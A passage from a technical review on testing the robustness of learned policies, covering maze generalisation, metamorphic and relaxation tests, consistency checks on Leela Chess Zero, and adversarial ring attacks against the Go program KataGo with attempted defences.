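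In many of the 60 game variants, the agents trained without noise did better. The advantage appeared with two learning algorithms, two ways of exploring and two levels of noise. It also appeared when the researchers changed the game in a more natural way. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ones.

Both groups scored lower when there was more noise. The benefit is relative to training in the noisy game, so the experiment compares training conditions, which a symmetry test does not do.

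Bono and colleagues looked for an explanation in the situations that the agents had explored. Training without noise was as good or better when both groups had tried nearly the same moves in the same states, but training with noise tended to do better when the noise led agents to states that the other group never saw. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The reported correlations are modest, at 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, and their positive sign contradicts the explanation under the paper's own definitions, so either the sign or a definition is probably wrong.

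The learning conditions may also matter. The researchers drew new noise before each game, so an agent trained with noise had to learn from transition probabilities that kept changing. With only 1,000 episodes, a stable game may be easier to learn from. Most of the results are for agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and Bono and colleagues leave open whether the effect carries over to deep reinforcement learning in general.

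### From tested shifts to untested ones

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a result that is relevant to how varied a test must be before its results can be applied to untested shifts. The result concerns agents that do well under a very large family of shifts. Each shift is an intervention that changes the value of a variable, such as the position of the goal, by a fixed rule and lets everything that depends on this variable respond as usual. The family contains all such changes to single variables and all random mixtures of them.

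Suppose an agent's expected reward is within δ of the best possible under every intervention in the family. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's choices under all these interventions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, including which variables affect which and how strongly. The model is exact when δ is zero, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The agent must therefore have learned such a model in some form. Conversely, an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out good choices under all of these shifts.

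A room with two doors shows how the reconstruction works. A prize is behind the left door with probability q and otherwise behind the right one. The tester doesn't know q, but the agent does. The tester now announces that, with probability λ, the prize will be moved to the right door wherever it was. The left door then has the prize with probability (1 − λ)q. An optimal agent chooses left as long as this is above one half and changes to right when

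(1 − λ)q = 1/2.

The tester raises λ from zero and watches for the change. If the change comes at λ = 0.375, q must be 0.8. An agent whose expected reward is only within δ of the best may change a little too early or too late. If δ is 0.05, a change at λ = 0.375 means that q is between 0.76 and 0.84.

A symmetry test of this agent would swap the doors and the prize's probabilities. The agent goes left in the original room and right in the mirrored one, which shows only that it believes q is greater than one half. An agent that believes q is 0.6 and one that believes it is 0.9 both pass. They choose different doors when the tester sets λ to 0.3. The first agent then gives the left door a 42% chance of hiding the prize and goes right, while the second gives it a 63% chance and goes left.

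Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this kind of uncertainty in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and ask what an observer who sees only its behaviour can predict about its actions in a new environment. Several models may fit the observed behaviour but lead to different choices in the new environment. They derive bounds on what the agent might do, and no method can narrow these bounds from behaviour alone without extra assumptions.

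In the example, the mirror test leaves every belief between 0.5 and 1 possible. If λ is more than one half, the left door has less than an even chance under all of these beliefs, so the observer knows the agent will go right. For any smaller λ above zero, the agent might choose either door. A limited test can support some predictions about new situations, but only where all the remaining explanations lead to the same prediction.

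Neither result applies directly to a learned maze policy. The 2024 theorem covers decisions that do not affect the other variables on which the reward depends. Choosing a door is such a decision, but walking through a maze is not, because each move changes the agent's position. The 2025 bounds require an agent that chooses its actions according to its model of the world, which the wall-following decision tree may not have had.

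Even so, the theorem's premise is demanding. Its interventions can change one variable while holding others fixed. For example, a tester can move the lava but not the goal to find out whether the agent's choices depend on the lava. A rotation or reflection moves the start, the goal and the lava together. If a policy is equivariant, its behaviour in one maze determines its behaviour in all the rotated and reflected versions, so running it on those versions cannot distinguish it from another equivariant policy that acts the same way in the original.

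Moving the lava also produces far more cases than the room's symmetries do. With the start and the goal fixed, there are 1,107,568 ways to place six lava cells in the lava world's room, though some of them block every route. The rotations and reflections that preserve the room's shape give only four versions of the training grid, all with the lava in the same six cells. Even the million other layouts don't include wind, a displaced view, changed rewards or any of the random mixtures that allowed the tester to find q.

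## Larger and denser mazes

A difficulty shift is a change between training and testing that makes the task harder or easier. Symmetry tests give no information about such shifts, because rotating or mirroring a maze does not change its size, wall density or shortest path length. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested did about equally well on mazes and their rotated copies, but its accuracy was a third lower in loop-free mazes than in open rooms.

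### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent chooses a correct move with probability 0.99 in every cell, however the maze is rotated or reflected. The probability that it makes no mistake on a path of L moves is 0.99^L, which is 90% for 10 moves, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. These figures are the same for all eight versions of a maze, so the agent passes a symmetry test at any length. Testing only 10-move mazes would give 90% on both the originals and the copies, and would not reveal the drop to 61% at 50 moves.

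The damage depends on whether the agent can undo its mistakes. If the maze has lava instead of walls, the first wrong step may end the episode. Arghal and colleagues allowed 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest path requires, so the agent could recover from some mistakes. The table compares the two cases, assuming that in the step-limit case each mistake takes the agent one cell further from the goal and so adds two moves.

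| Right moves | Success if any mistake is fatal: 10-move path | 50-move path | Success with the step limit: 10-move path | 50-move path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 85% | 97% |
| 80% | 11% | under 0.01% | 46% | 26% |

With the step limit, the 90% agent does better on the longer path. An agent that makes mistakes on a share e of its moves gets closer to the goal by 1 − 2e cells per move on average. To cover L cells in 1.5L moves, it must average at least 2/3 of a cell per move, so e can be at most 1/6. On longer paths, the share of mistakes in each run tends to be closer to e, so the success rate approaches 100% for agents with more than 83% right moves and zero for agents with fewer.

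This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. A deterministic agent that takes a wrong step in some cell will repeat it each time it returns, so it can go back and forth between two cells until time runs out. The error rate may also rise in harder mazes, as it did for the language model. A tester can use the calculation as a baseline. If success falls faster than it predicts, the agent is probably choosing worse moves in the harder mazes as well as needing more moves.

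### Difficulty depends on the solver

A maze can be harder because it is larger, has a longer path or denser walls, or contains more loops or misleading branches. These properties can vary independently. Crossing an open 15 × 15 room from corner to corner takes 28 moves, but an agent can reach the goal by always moving closer to it. A winding corridor without branches can be far longer, yet the only wrong move is to turn back.

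Loops are the most awkward case. Below are the dead-end maze from the language model section and then the same maze with one wall removed.

```
original                one wall removed

.  .  .  .  .           .  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .           .  #  #  #  .
S  .  .  #  G           S  .  .  .  G
```

Removing the wall shortens the best route from eight moves to four and gets rid of the dead end, so the task is easier for anyone walking through the maze. But some methods can solve only the original. Dead-end filling, for example, repeatedly fills any open cell that has just one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until no such cell is left. In the original maze, it fills the two cells to the right of the start, leaving only the route. In the second maze, every cell has two open neighbours, so the method fills nothing and leaves both routes.

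### Networks that handled size but not loops

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found this weakness in neural networks. The networks receive a picture of the whole maze and produce a second picture in which the route is white and everything else is black, rather than moving through the maze as a policy would. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced this task with mazes from 9 × 9 to 13 × 13 pixels and counted a solution as correct only if every pixel was right.

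Knutson and colleagues tested the best networks from two 2022 papers. DT-Net, by Bansal and colleagues, is a recurrent network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run more repetitions on a larger maze. PI-Net, by Anil and colleagues, is an implicit network, whose answer is defined by an internal state that another repetition would leave unchanged. Both had trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 pixels that had no loops and always started at a dead end. The original papers had tested them on larger mazes of the same kind, and researchers had suggested that such networks succeed by learning a step-by-step method that works at any size.

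Knutson and colleagues varied the size, the position of the start and the number of loops separately.

| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100% | 100% |
| Larger, up to 99 × 99 | 100% | nearly 100% on smaller sizes, lower above 59 × 59 |
| 9 × 9, start not restricted to dead ends | 72% | 94% |
| With loops | falls rapidly as loops are added | almost the same as DT-Net |

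DT-Net solved all 100 mazes at every size when it could run for 3,000 repetitions, including 99 × 99 mazes, which have 121 times as many pixels as the training mazes. PI-Net's result depended on how much memory its solver could use. It failed on every 49 × 49 maze with the limit of 40 stored steps that Anil and colleagues appear to have used, and Knutson and colleagues had to raise the limit to 1,000.

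Extra repetitions did not help DT-Net with loops, and they did not overcome the change of start for either network. Accuracy fell as the number of openings around the start rose, and the wrong pixels were often in the start cell or right beside it. The share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew, so this weakness has little to do with size.

A symmetry test could not have found either weakness, because rotations and reflections preserve the number of loops and the number of openings around the start. Swapping the start and the goal might have exposed the problem with the start, because the training rule put only the start at a dead end and a swapped route could begin at a junction.

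The failures with loops suggested that DT-Net had learned dead-end filling. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net and the dead-end filling algorithm on about 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops, always starting at a dead end. The two gave the same answer on 98.8% of the mazes, including some where that answer was wrong. But unlike DT-Net, dead-end filling works from any start, so the network had learned only an approximation of it. PI-Net's answers often looked similar but were missing pieces of the route.

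The researchers see a possible link to goal misgeneralisation. In a loop-free maze, dead-end filling leaves exactly the shortest route, so training does not distinguish dead-end filling from finding the shortest route. They suggest that the networks may learn the simplest method that fits the training data.

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with some loops, which they made by opening walls at random. Opening each wall with a probability of only 0.01 raised overall accuracy sharply, especially for DT-Net. However, the networks generalized less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match their answers to a known method. When only maze size changed, DT-Net trained without loops still performed best.

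Bansal and colleagues had proposed that DT-Net works because its internal state settles at a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues tracked the state through 400 late repetitions and found that it usually kept alternating between two points. It did so in all 100 mazes of size 39 × 39, yet DT-Net solved them. A program that runs until the state stops changing could therefore run forever on a maze that DT-Net has already solved. PI-Net's state did settle in every maze, but PI-Net made more mistakes on large ones.

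### Built-in symmetry and harder levels

In their LavaCrossing experiment, Weissenbacher and colleagues also tested whether building rotations into a network helps it cope with harder versions of its task. The agents trained on levels with one or two rivers of lava, then faced levels with three. The table gives average rewards for the ordinary convolutional network and for three versions of the transformer with built-in rotations. The transformer's local layers process small neighbourhoods of the picture, and its global layers process the whole picture.

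| Network | Two rivers, as in training | Rotated levels | Three rivers, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Transformer, one local and two global layers | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Transformer, one local and one global layer | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Transformer, two global layers only | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

All three transformers scored 0.91 on rotated levels, but their scores on levels with three rivers ranged from 0.03 to 0.46. Nothing in the rotation scores indicated that one of them would fail almost completely. The ordinary network failed every rotated level but had the highest score with three rivers.

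This last result counts against the idea that built-in rotations also help on tasks without rotation symmetry, but it doesn't show that they hurt performance. The gap between 0.54 and 0.46 is only about 1.7 standard errors if the reported spreads are standard deviations over the 200 test episodes.

Built-in symmetry helped much more in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020). The agent had to find a goal in a 5 × 5 room without inner walls. It trained on 1 to 16 combinations of start and goal, and each test put the goal in a cell that had never held the goal in training. Episodes lasted at most 100 moves, and each result is an average over 20 repetitions of the whole experiment.

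Charniak began with deep Q-learning, which estimates a value for each move and always takes the move with the highest value. The agents reached the new goal in at most 9% of tests and got stuck in a loop in nearly all the others. The table shows the results after Charniak switched to REINFORCE, which learns the probabilities of the moves directly, and made two further changes.

| Training combinations | REINFORCE | Agent always at the centre of the picture | Rotations and reflections also built in |
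|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 89% |
| 2 | 20% | 62% | 91% |
| 4 | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 16 | 28% | 90% | 100% |

By a rough calculation, an agent that moved at random would reach the goal within 100 moves in about 80% of these tests. An agent that reaches it in only 18% does worse than chance and must have learned something harmful. Charniak observed that Q-learning agents trained with one goal still headed for the old goal's position. Wasted moves are therefore a better measure of skill than the completion rate. With 16 training combinations, centring the picture on the agent reduced wasted moves to 2.3 per completed episode, and building in the symmetries reduced them to 0.14.

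When the image is centred on the agent, built-in symmetry lets the agent learn about up to eight goal positions from one example. But the test rooms were no larger than the training rooms and had no more walls. Charniak's result concerns new goal positions and does not contradict the LavaCrossing scores, because extra lava creates layouts that are not rotations or reflections of any training layout.

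### Testing with easier versions

Measuring the decline directly requires harder test mazes, but a low score there might be the best any policy could achieve. In a maze, a program can check this by computing the shortest path, but in heavy traffic or on rough ground the best possible result is often unknown. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of determining whether an output is correct.

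Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking a relation between two runs, as a symmetry test does. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses a different relation. A policy that succeeds in some state should also succeed in an easier version of that state, which the paper calls a relaxation.

Let F(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and F\*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. If t is a relaxation of s, then F\*(t) ≤ F\*(s). Now suppose the policy fails more often from t than from s. Then

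F(π, t) > F(π, s) ≥ F\*(s) ≥ F\*(t),

so some other policy would fail less often from t, and the tester has found an avoidable weakness without knowing F\*. Under a symmetry, each of the two mazes is a relaxation of the other, so a difference in either direction reveals a fault.

The maze with one wall removed is a relaxation of the original if the task is to mark any valid route, because the old route is still open. Dead-end filling solves the original but marks both routes in the relaxed version, which is not a valid answer. A tester could therefore have found DT-Net's trouble with loops by taking ordinary training mazes and opening one wall at a time. (If only the shortest route counts, the relation fails, since the old answer may no longer be right.)

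Eniser and colleagues applied the idea to three simulated tasks with well-trained policies. In each task, a simple change makes a state easier, and the reverse change makes it harder.

- On a two-lane highway, they remove a car ahead of the agent.
- For a spacecraft landing on the moon, they lower the ground, which gives it more time.
- For a two-legged robot, they smooth the terrain.

Their program first collects varied states by letting the agent wander and keeping only states that differ enough from those already collected. It then tries up to 500 small changes to each state. Small changes work best because a policy rarely fails in a state much easier than one it can handle.

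In the highway task, the researchers could also compute the best possible result. The method found 553 weaknesses per test run on average, compared with 589 for the exact calculation. In the landing task, at least half of the crashes they examined were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have made the policy look worse than it was.

The method can report faults that are due to chance. Eniser and colleagues estimated each failure probability from 50 runs and reported a fault if any of the harder states had a lower estimate than the original state. Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time in a state and in all 500 altered versions, and no policy could do better. If the runs are independent, the method would falsely report a fault more than 99% of the time. The researchers leave confidence bounds to future work. They also used a check that needs less computation, which fixes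 the simulator's random numbers and compares single runs. It can report a fault where the policy was only unlucky, but in the landing task 98% of its reports agreed with the check based on 50 runs.

A tester has to invent the easier states by hand in this approach. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derive them from a formal description of the task. They work with planning problems that have no randomness, where a fault is any state from which the policy's plan costs more than the cheapest one. Their program splits the variables that describe a state into groups, works out for each group how much a change can affect the cost, and adds up the results. This gives a number D(s, t), a guarantee that the cheapest plan from t costs at least D less than the cheapest plan from s. If c is the cost of the policy's own plan, t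 is a fault whenever

c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t).

For example, suppose t is guaranteed to be at least 2 moves closer to the goal than s. If the policy takes 8 moves from s and 7 from t, it has a fault at t, even though it did better there, because 6 moves would have been enough. D can also be negative. If t is at most 2 moves harder than s, a policy that takes 8 moves from s should take no more than 10 from t. The tester can therefore also use harder states, provided there is a limit on how much harder they are.

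Eisenhut and colleagues tested policies that could solve every benchmark problem from its initial state, and still found many faults in other states. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, at least one of their methods found a fault in 84.1% of the states tested. Comparing each state with up to ten altered ones found a fault in only 11.0%. In Transport, where trucks deliver packages, the figures were 35.6% and 25.0%. The best results came from a combination that recorded the value of the best known plan for each state, passed it on to related states, and ran a conventional search when it was not enough. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, instead compare different policies on the same problem. If one policy finds a better plan than another from the same state, the other's plan is not optimal.

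*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes metamorphic relations as "necessary, but not sufficient" for correctness, and the Gripper figures illustrate this limit. A policy that breaks a relation has a fault, but a policy can satisfy them all and still have many faults. For example, the agent that gets 99% of its moves right succeeds more often on shorter paths than on longer ones, as the relaxation relation requires, and equally often on rotated copies. It passes both tests, but if mistakes are fatal, it still fails 39% of the time on 50-move paths.

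Gimitest is an open-source tool that lets testers change a simulated environment before or after any step and record what the policy does. Gross and colleagues used it to apply the relaxation test to the cart-pole task, making the start easier by tilting the pole less. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from the harder start and failed from the easier one. These typically involved large or negative starting angles and positions. The task is left-right symmetric, so if failures are concentrated at negative values, the cause could be a left-right bias in the policy, which a mirror test would check.

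Another of their experiments contains a violation of symmetry that they do not mention. Two learned agents played Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns, here numbered 0 to 6. The researchers chose the column for the first player's opening disc. The second player won when that disc was in column 0, 3, 4 or 6 and lost when it was in column 1, 2 or 5. Columns 2 and 4 are mirror images, so their results should match if both agents treat the left and right sides alike. At least one agent therefore treats the sides differently, but it is impossible to tell which from the win record alone.

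Researchers are also applying metamorphic testing to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision Language Action Enabled Robots* (2026) notes that without this method, a tester has to define a correct outcome for every instruction, which is complex and does not carry over to new instructions. With a relaxation, the tester needs only a pair of scenes. For instance, a robot that can put a carrot on a plate among distracting objects should succeed at least as often without those objects.

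## Go and chess programs on symmetric boards

Metamorphic relations are most useful where nobody knows the right answer. This is true of chess and Go at the highest level, because the best programs play far better than any person who might check their moves. Both games also have board symmetries, so a tester can find out whether passing a symmetry test is stronger evidence of robustness when the policy is very skilful.

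### Which symmetries each game has

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a square grid, usually 19 × 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. None of these rules refers to a direction, so all eight rotations and reflections of the square are symmetries of the game. The empty board looks the same under all eight, so only 55 of the 361 possible first moves are distinct up to symmetry.

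Chess has fewer symmetries than Go because pawns only move forward and castling differs between the king's side and the queen's side, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Which symmetries remain depends on the position.

| Position | Rotations and reflections that preserve the game |
|---|---|
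| Go, any position | All eight |
| Chess, no pawns and no castling rights | All eight |
| Chess, pawns but no castling rights | No change, mirror left to right |
| Chess, castling rights remain | No change |

Chess also has a symmetry that exchanges the players. Every position has an equivalent in which the board is reflected across the line between the fourth and fifth ranks, every piece changes colour, and the other side is to move.

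### Checking a chess program against itself

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used these symmetries to look for errors in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays at a superhuman level. Leela combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers ran it without randomness, so any difference between its ratings of two equivalent boards is not due to chance.

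They generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, in which both players had the same four pieces. They applied seven board symmetries to each position and recorded the largest difference in Leela's ratings. Three other checks each used 400,000 positions from a database of games. One swapped the players. Another compared the ratings before and after a forced move, which cannot change the value of a position because the player has no alternative. The last made the same comparison for Leela's recommended move. The table shows how often the ratings differed by more than a given amount.

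| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Players exchanged | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Rotations and reflections produced differences larger than 0.5 in about 180 of the 200,000 positions. If a draw counts as half a win, a difference of 0.5 is 25 percentage points of expected score.

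The rows are not directly comparable. The first row uses the largest of several differences, which raises its failure rate, and its artificial positions rarely occur in master games. The difference between 20.2% and 0.4% therefore doesn't show that Leela is less robust to rotation than to an exchange of players.

A failed check proves an error even if nobody knows the true value v\* of the position. Equivalent boards s and gs have the same true value, so Leela's ratings v must satisfy

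|v(gs) − v(s)| ≤ |v(gs) − v\*| + |v(s) − v\*|.

At least one of the two ratings is therefore wrong by at least half of their difference, although the check cannot show which one.

As with other metamorphic relations, passing a check proves much less than failing one, because a program that makes the same mistake on every equivalent board also passes. Where an exact answer is available, a tester can look for such mistakes by comparing the program's answer with it. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) does this for Go, using endgame puzzles for which a solver can compute perfect play.

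More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Searching eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If this trend continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's ratings differ more. They ran it three times against a version of Leela that searched 1,600 positions per rating.

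| Difference in rating | Random positions | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

The algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling did, but several times as many large ones. A tester who counted all differences above 0.05 would have concluded that the random positions were harder for Leela.

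The researchers also found inconsistencies in Stockfish, a superhuman program that uses a different kind of search. Rotating and mirroring boards can therefore expose mistakes in very strong programs, if the program treats the orientations differently.

### How KataGo uses symmetry

Go programs often have some protection against such differences. Silver and colleagues report that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight rotated and reflected versions of each position. During play, it also rotated or reflected the board at random before each evaluation by its network. Its successor AlphaZero did neither, because its designers wanted one method for Go, chess and shogi. It still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The two programs also differed in other ways, but the result shows that a Go program can become extremely strong without these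 techniques.

KataGo is an open-source program that learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu describes an ordinary convolutional network whose weights are not tied under rotation, and mentions no rotated or mirrored copies of the training positions. The design does treat the two colours alike, since the network's input labels stones as "own" and "opponent" instead of black and white, and gives the compensation points for moving second from the current player's perspective.

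KataGo uses the board's symmetries during play. According to its example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, it gives the network a randomly oriented board at each evaluation unless the user turns this off. The user can also have it average the network's output over several orientations of the current position. When the position is its own mirror image, KataGo searches only one of each set of equivalent moves.

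Like orbit averaging, the random orientation makes KataGo's evaluations symmetric regardless of what the network has learned. A position and its rotated copy have the same chance of receiving each possible evaluation, so a symmetry test of the whole program would check little more than the code. To test the network itself, the tester would have to turn off the random orientation and compare the network's outputs for the eight orientations of a position.

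KataGo shows that a program can treat all orientations alike and still have a serious weakness. Yet developers sometimes expect symmetry to improve generalisation and robustness. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes a program that trains with a random symmetry at every step, and calls the use of symmetry crucial for both.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

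In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict replies, but had no access to the network's weights. Training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
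|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The win rates in the last two rows are less precise because they cover only 50 games each. The 95% Wilson interval for the bottom row is 58% to 83%, so the adversary's true win rate is probably still above half.

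The adversary wins without playing well, and human amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

The weakness extends beyond one program and one sequence of moves. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

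A ring of stones remains a ring when the board is rotated or reflected. KataGo is as likely to lose a rotated version of one of these games, with the adversary's moves rotated too, as it is to lose the original. A tester who played 1,000 games in each of the eight orientations would expect the adversary to win about 97.3% of the games in each, with no difference between orientations. KataGo's low win rate would reveal this weakness, but only to a tester who already had an opponent that builds rings.

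KataGo's opening books for small boards also had blind spots, even though these collections of analysed opening moves take full account of symmetry. An update in February 2026 resolved various blind spots in the 9 × 9 books.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary from winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo and against two defences of their own.

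For one of these, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the other, they tested whether convolutional networks were the cause, since these analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

| Defence | How the new adversary won | Positions searched per move | Won by the adversary |
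|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
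| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. All the other attacks in the table are variations on the ring.

The defences made successful attacks harder, and the adversary with the long ring almost stopped winning when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move. But the protection did not carry over well between rings that differed in size, location and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues consider these differences subtle for a human player, who could still defend correctly.

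Training on rotated and mirrored copies of the positions would not have closed this gap. It would have taught the program to recognise a given ring in eight orientations, but the new adversaries won with rings of other sizes and shapes, which no rotation or reflection can produce.

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. This would resemble the maze networks' failure on mazes with loops. However, the vision transformer had the same weakness, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training, because playing only against copies of itself may never reward a program for exploring such positions.

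### Average-case and worst-case robustness

A policy has good average-case robustness if it performs well on average over the situations a tester expects, weighted by their probability. It has good worst-case robustness if it performs well in every situation within some allowed set. For a Go program, the situations are opponents, and the allowed set contains any opponent that plays legal moves.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose that a dangerous ring appears in one ordinary game out of 10,000 and that KataGo always loses those games. Its average success rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a tester who runs 1,000 ordinary games has only about a 10% chance of seeing a ring. Tail measures don't help much, since the average over the worst 2% of games falls by at most half a percentage point. The adversary, however, can create a ring in nearly every game.

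Ordinary users seem to have missed the problem for this reason. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their work.

Some adversaries can find the worst case without a long training run. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) tests models that predict the next move from the record of a game. At each turn, one adversary tries the legal moves and plays the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Another plays the move that causes the largest error when a separate classifier reads the board position from the model's internal state. Both play only legal moves, so any illegal reply is the model's mistake.

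### Is an adversary too harsh a test?

One can object that no practical policy would survive an adversarial test. Perfect play in Go is infeasible, so every program must lose to some opponent, and an adversary that trains against a fixed copy of the program has a great advantage. Ordinary distribution shift, such as a change to the walls of a maze, is not designed to exploit the agent's mistakes.

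This objection is right about many uses of a policy. If the mazes come from a random generator, or the changes come from weather and wear, the average over the expected situations is the natural standard. A tail measure should accompany it when a single failure would be serious. The number of episodes also matters, because a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 will probably not appear in 100 episodes but should appear about 100 times in a million.

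A policy should be judged by its worst case when someone can profit from a failure and can try repeatedly to cause one, as with a Go bot on a public server. Wang and colleagues name automated trading and autonomous vehicles as areas where similar failures could be dire. The two call for somewhat different tests because a trading program faces competitors who gain from its mistakes, while a vehicle mostly faces rare, unplanned situations unless someone deliberately tries to confuse it.

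People who lack the resources to discover an attack can also learn to use it. Training the adversary took more than 2,200 days of computation on a single graphics processor, but a skilled human who has studied the ring attack can use it without a computer. After publication, other players used it against several more programs.

Tseng and colleagues propose three standards that are less demanding than perfect play. A program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. Training an adversary to beat it should take a large amount of computation. It should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching longer. The defended programs still failed the first standard because they lost to rings that a human would have handled correctly.
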